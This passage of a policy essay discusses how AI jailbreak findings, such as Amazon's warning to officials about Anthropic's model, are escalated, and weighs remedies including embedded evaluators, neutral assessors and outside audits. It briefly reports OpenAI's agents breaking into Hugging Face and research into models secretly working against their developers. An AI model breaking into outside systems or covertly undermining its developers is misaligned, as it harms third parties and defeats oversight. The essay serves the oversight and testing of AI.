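Export controls can also interfere with disclosure directly. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered vulnerability reports. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders. If officials treated a jailbreak as controlled technology, an American researcher might need a licence to describe it to a colleague in London.

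Officials can leak secrets too. In June Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to CISA about a contractor who had left credentials for the agency's AWS accounts on a public website. The credentials reportedly still worked 48 hours after two research firms warned the agency.

On balance, a provider should be free to warn the government about a partner's model. The stronger objections concern how Amazon's warning was checked and what officials did with it. Several remedies address these objections.

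### Remedies

| Remedy | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agreed escalation rules | A draft severity scale, with no public rule on when a provider may go to officials |
| The same test on every comparable model | Anthropic did this after the order; no known standing requirement |
| Declared interests | No known requirement |
| Separation from sales staff | Amazon's internal arrangements aren't public |
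| A neutral assessor | CAISI tests models by agreement, but officials don't have to wait for its opinion |
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic since October; OpenAI signed narrower agreements in November |
| Outside auditors | Six companies pledged in September to use them; Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign |

An escalation rule would set out in advance who reports a jailbreak to whom. Amazon and Anthropic could agree, for instance, that Amazon tells Anthropic about a jailbreak at once, that Anthropic tries to reproduce it within a day, and that either company may report it to CAISI after three days, or immediately if there are signs of an attack. The rule should set a time limit rather than give Anthropic a veto, because a developer that could delay a report indefinitely would be tempted to do so. Anthropic's promise to notify the government about significant jailbreaks is useful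 but doesn't bind Amazon.

Running the same test on other models would have helped most in June. Testing five flaws on eight models, with 20 attempts at each, requires 800 runs and might take only a day. Amazon is unusually well placed to do this because Bedrock offers many developers' models, although it might need each developer's permission. It should include Nova, if only because people will ask about it. The results could also make officials' decision harder, because they would have to restrict all the models, restrict none, or explain why they had singled one out.

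A tester could declare its interests in one paragraph at the top of a report. This disclosure probably wouldn't have changed the outcome in June, since officials knew that Amazon was Anthropic's partner, but it would help a senator or a journalist who reads the report later. Anthropic's tests of rival models need the same disclosure.

Investment banks have long separated their analysts from their deal-makers, and a cloud provider could likewise separate its red team from the people who sell Nova and Bedrock. That wouldn't have been enough in this case, because Jassy is in charge of both groups and made the call himself. Under a stricter rule, the head of security would send the findings to a technical agency following a written procedure, so the chief executive wouldn't choose when to disclose them or to whom.

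CAISI is the obvious neutral assessor between Amazon and Anthropic, because it has no shares in Anthropic and no model to sell. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter against the order, argued in comments that Mowshowitz quotes that CAISI is supposed to make such judgements instead of political officials in the White House. But CAISI is much less neutral between Anthropic and the government, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. A second opinion from the UK's AI Security Institute would help address that conflict.

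### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would do the same. A month later, Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). One is that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates, which would rule out Amazon because it holds equity in Anthropic.

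The first team came from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks and incidents. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them.

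Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over publication to protect their trade secrets. Both companies also choose their own evaluators.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or ask it to leave.

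OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Altman had promised "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

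These teams mostly look for different problems from the one Amazon found. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, for example, Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. Developers need testing both during development and after it, because Amazon's researchers found a problem in a finished model that Anthropic's staff apparently hadn't.

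An embedded team from METR could still have helped in June. It could have checked Anthropic's claim that weaker models did the same and reported the result to officials, without having an investment to protect. But officials might not have listened. Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on real decisions.

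On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord isn't legally enforceable, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method.

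Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Earlier that month, Amazon had called for "rigorous testing and strong safeguards" without saying whether it would match the other companies' safety commitments. Google is therefore the only one of the three big cloud providers to have promised an outside audit under the accord. That promise covers Google's controls on its own models, but not how its researchers test a partner's model or decide whom to tell about their findings.
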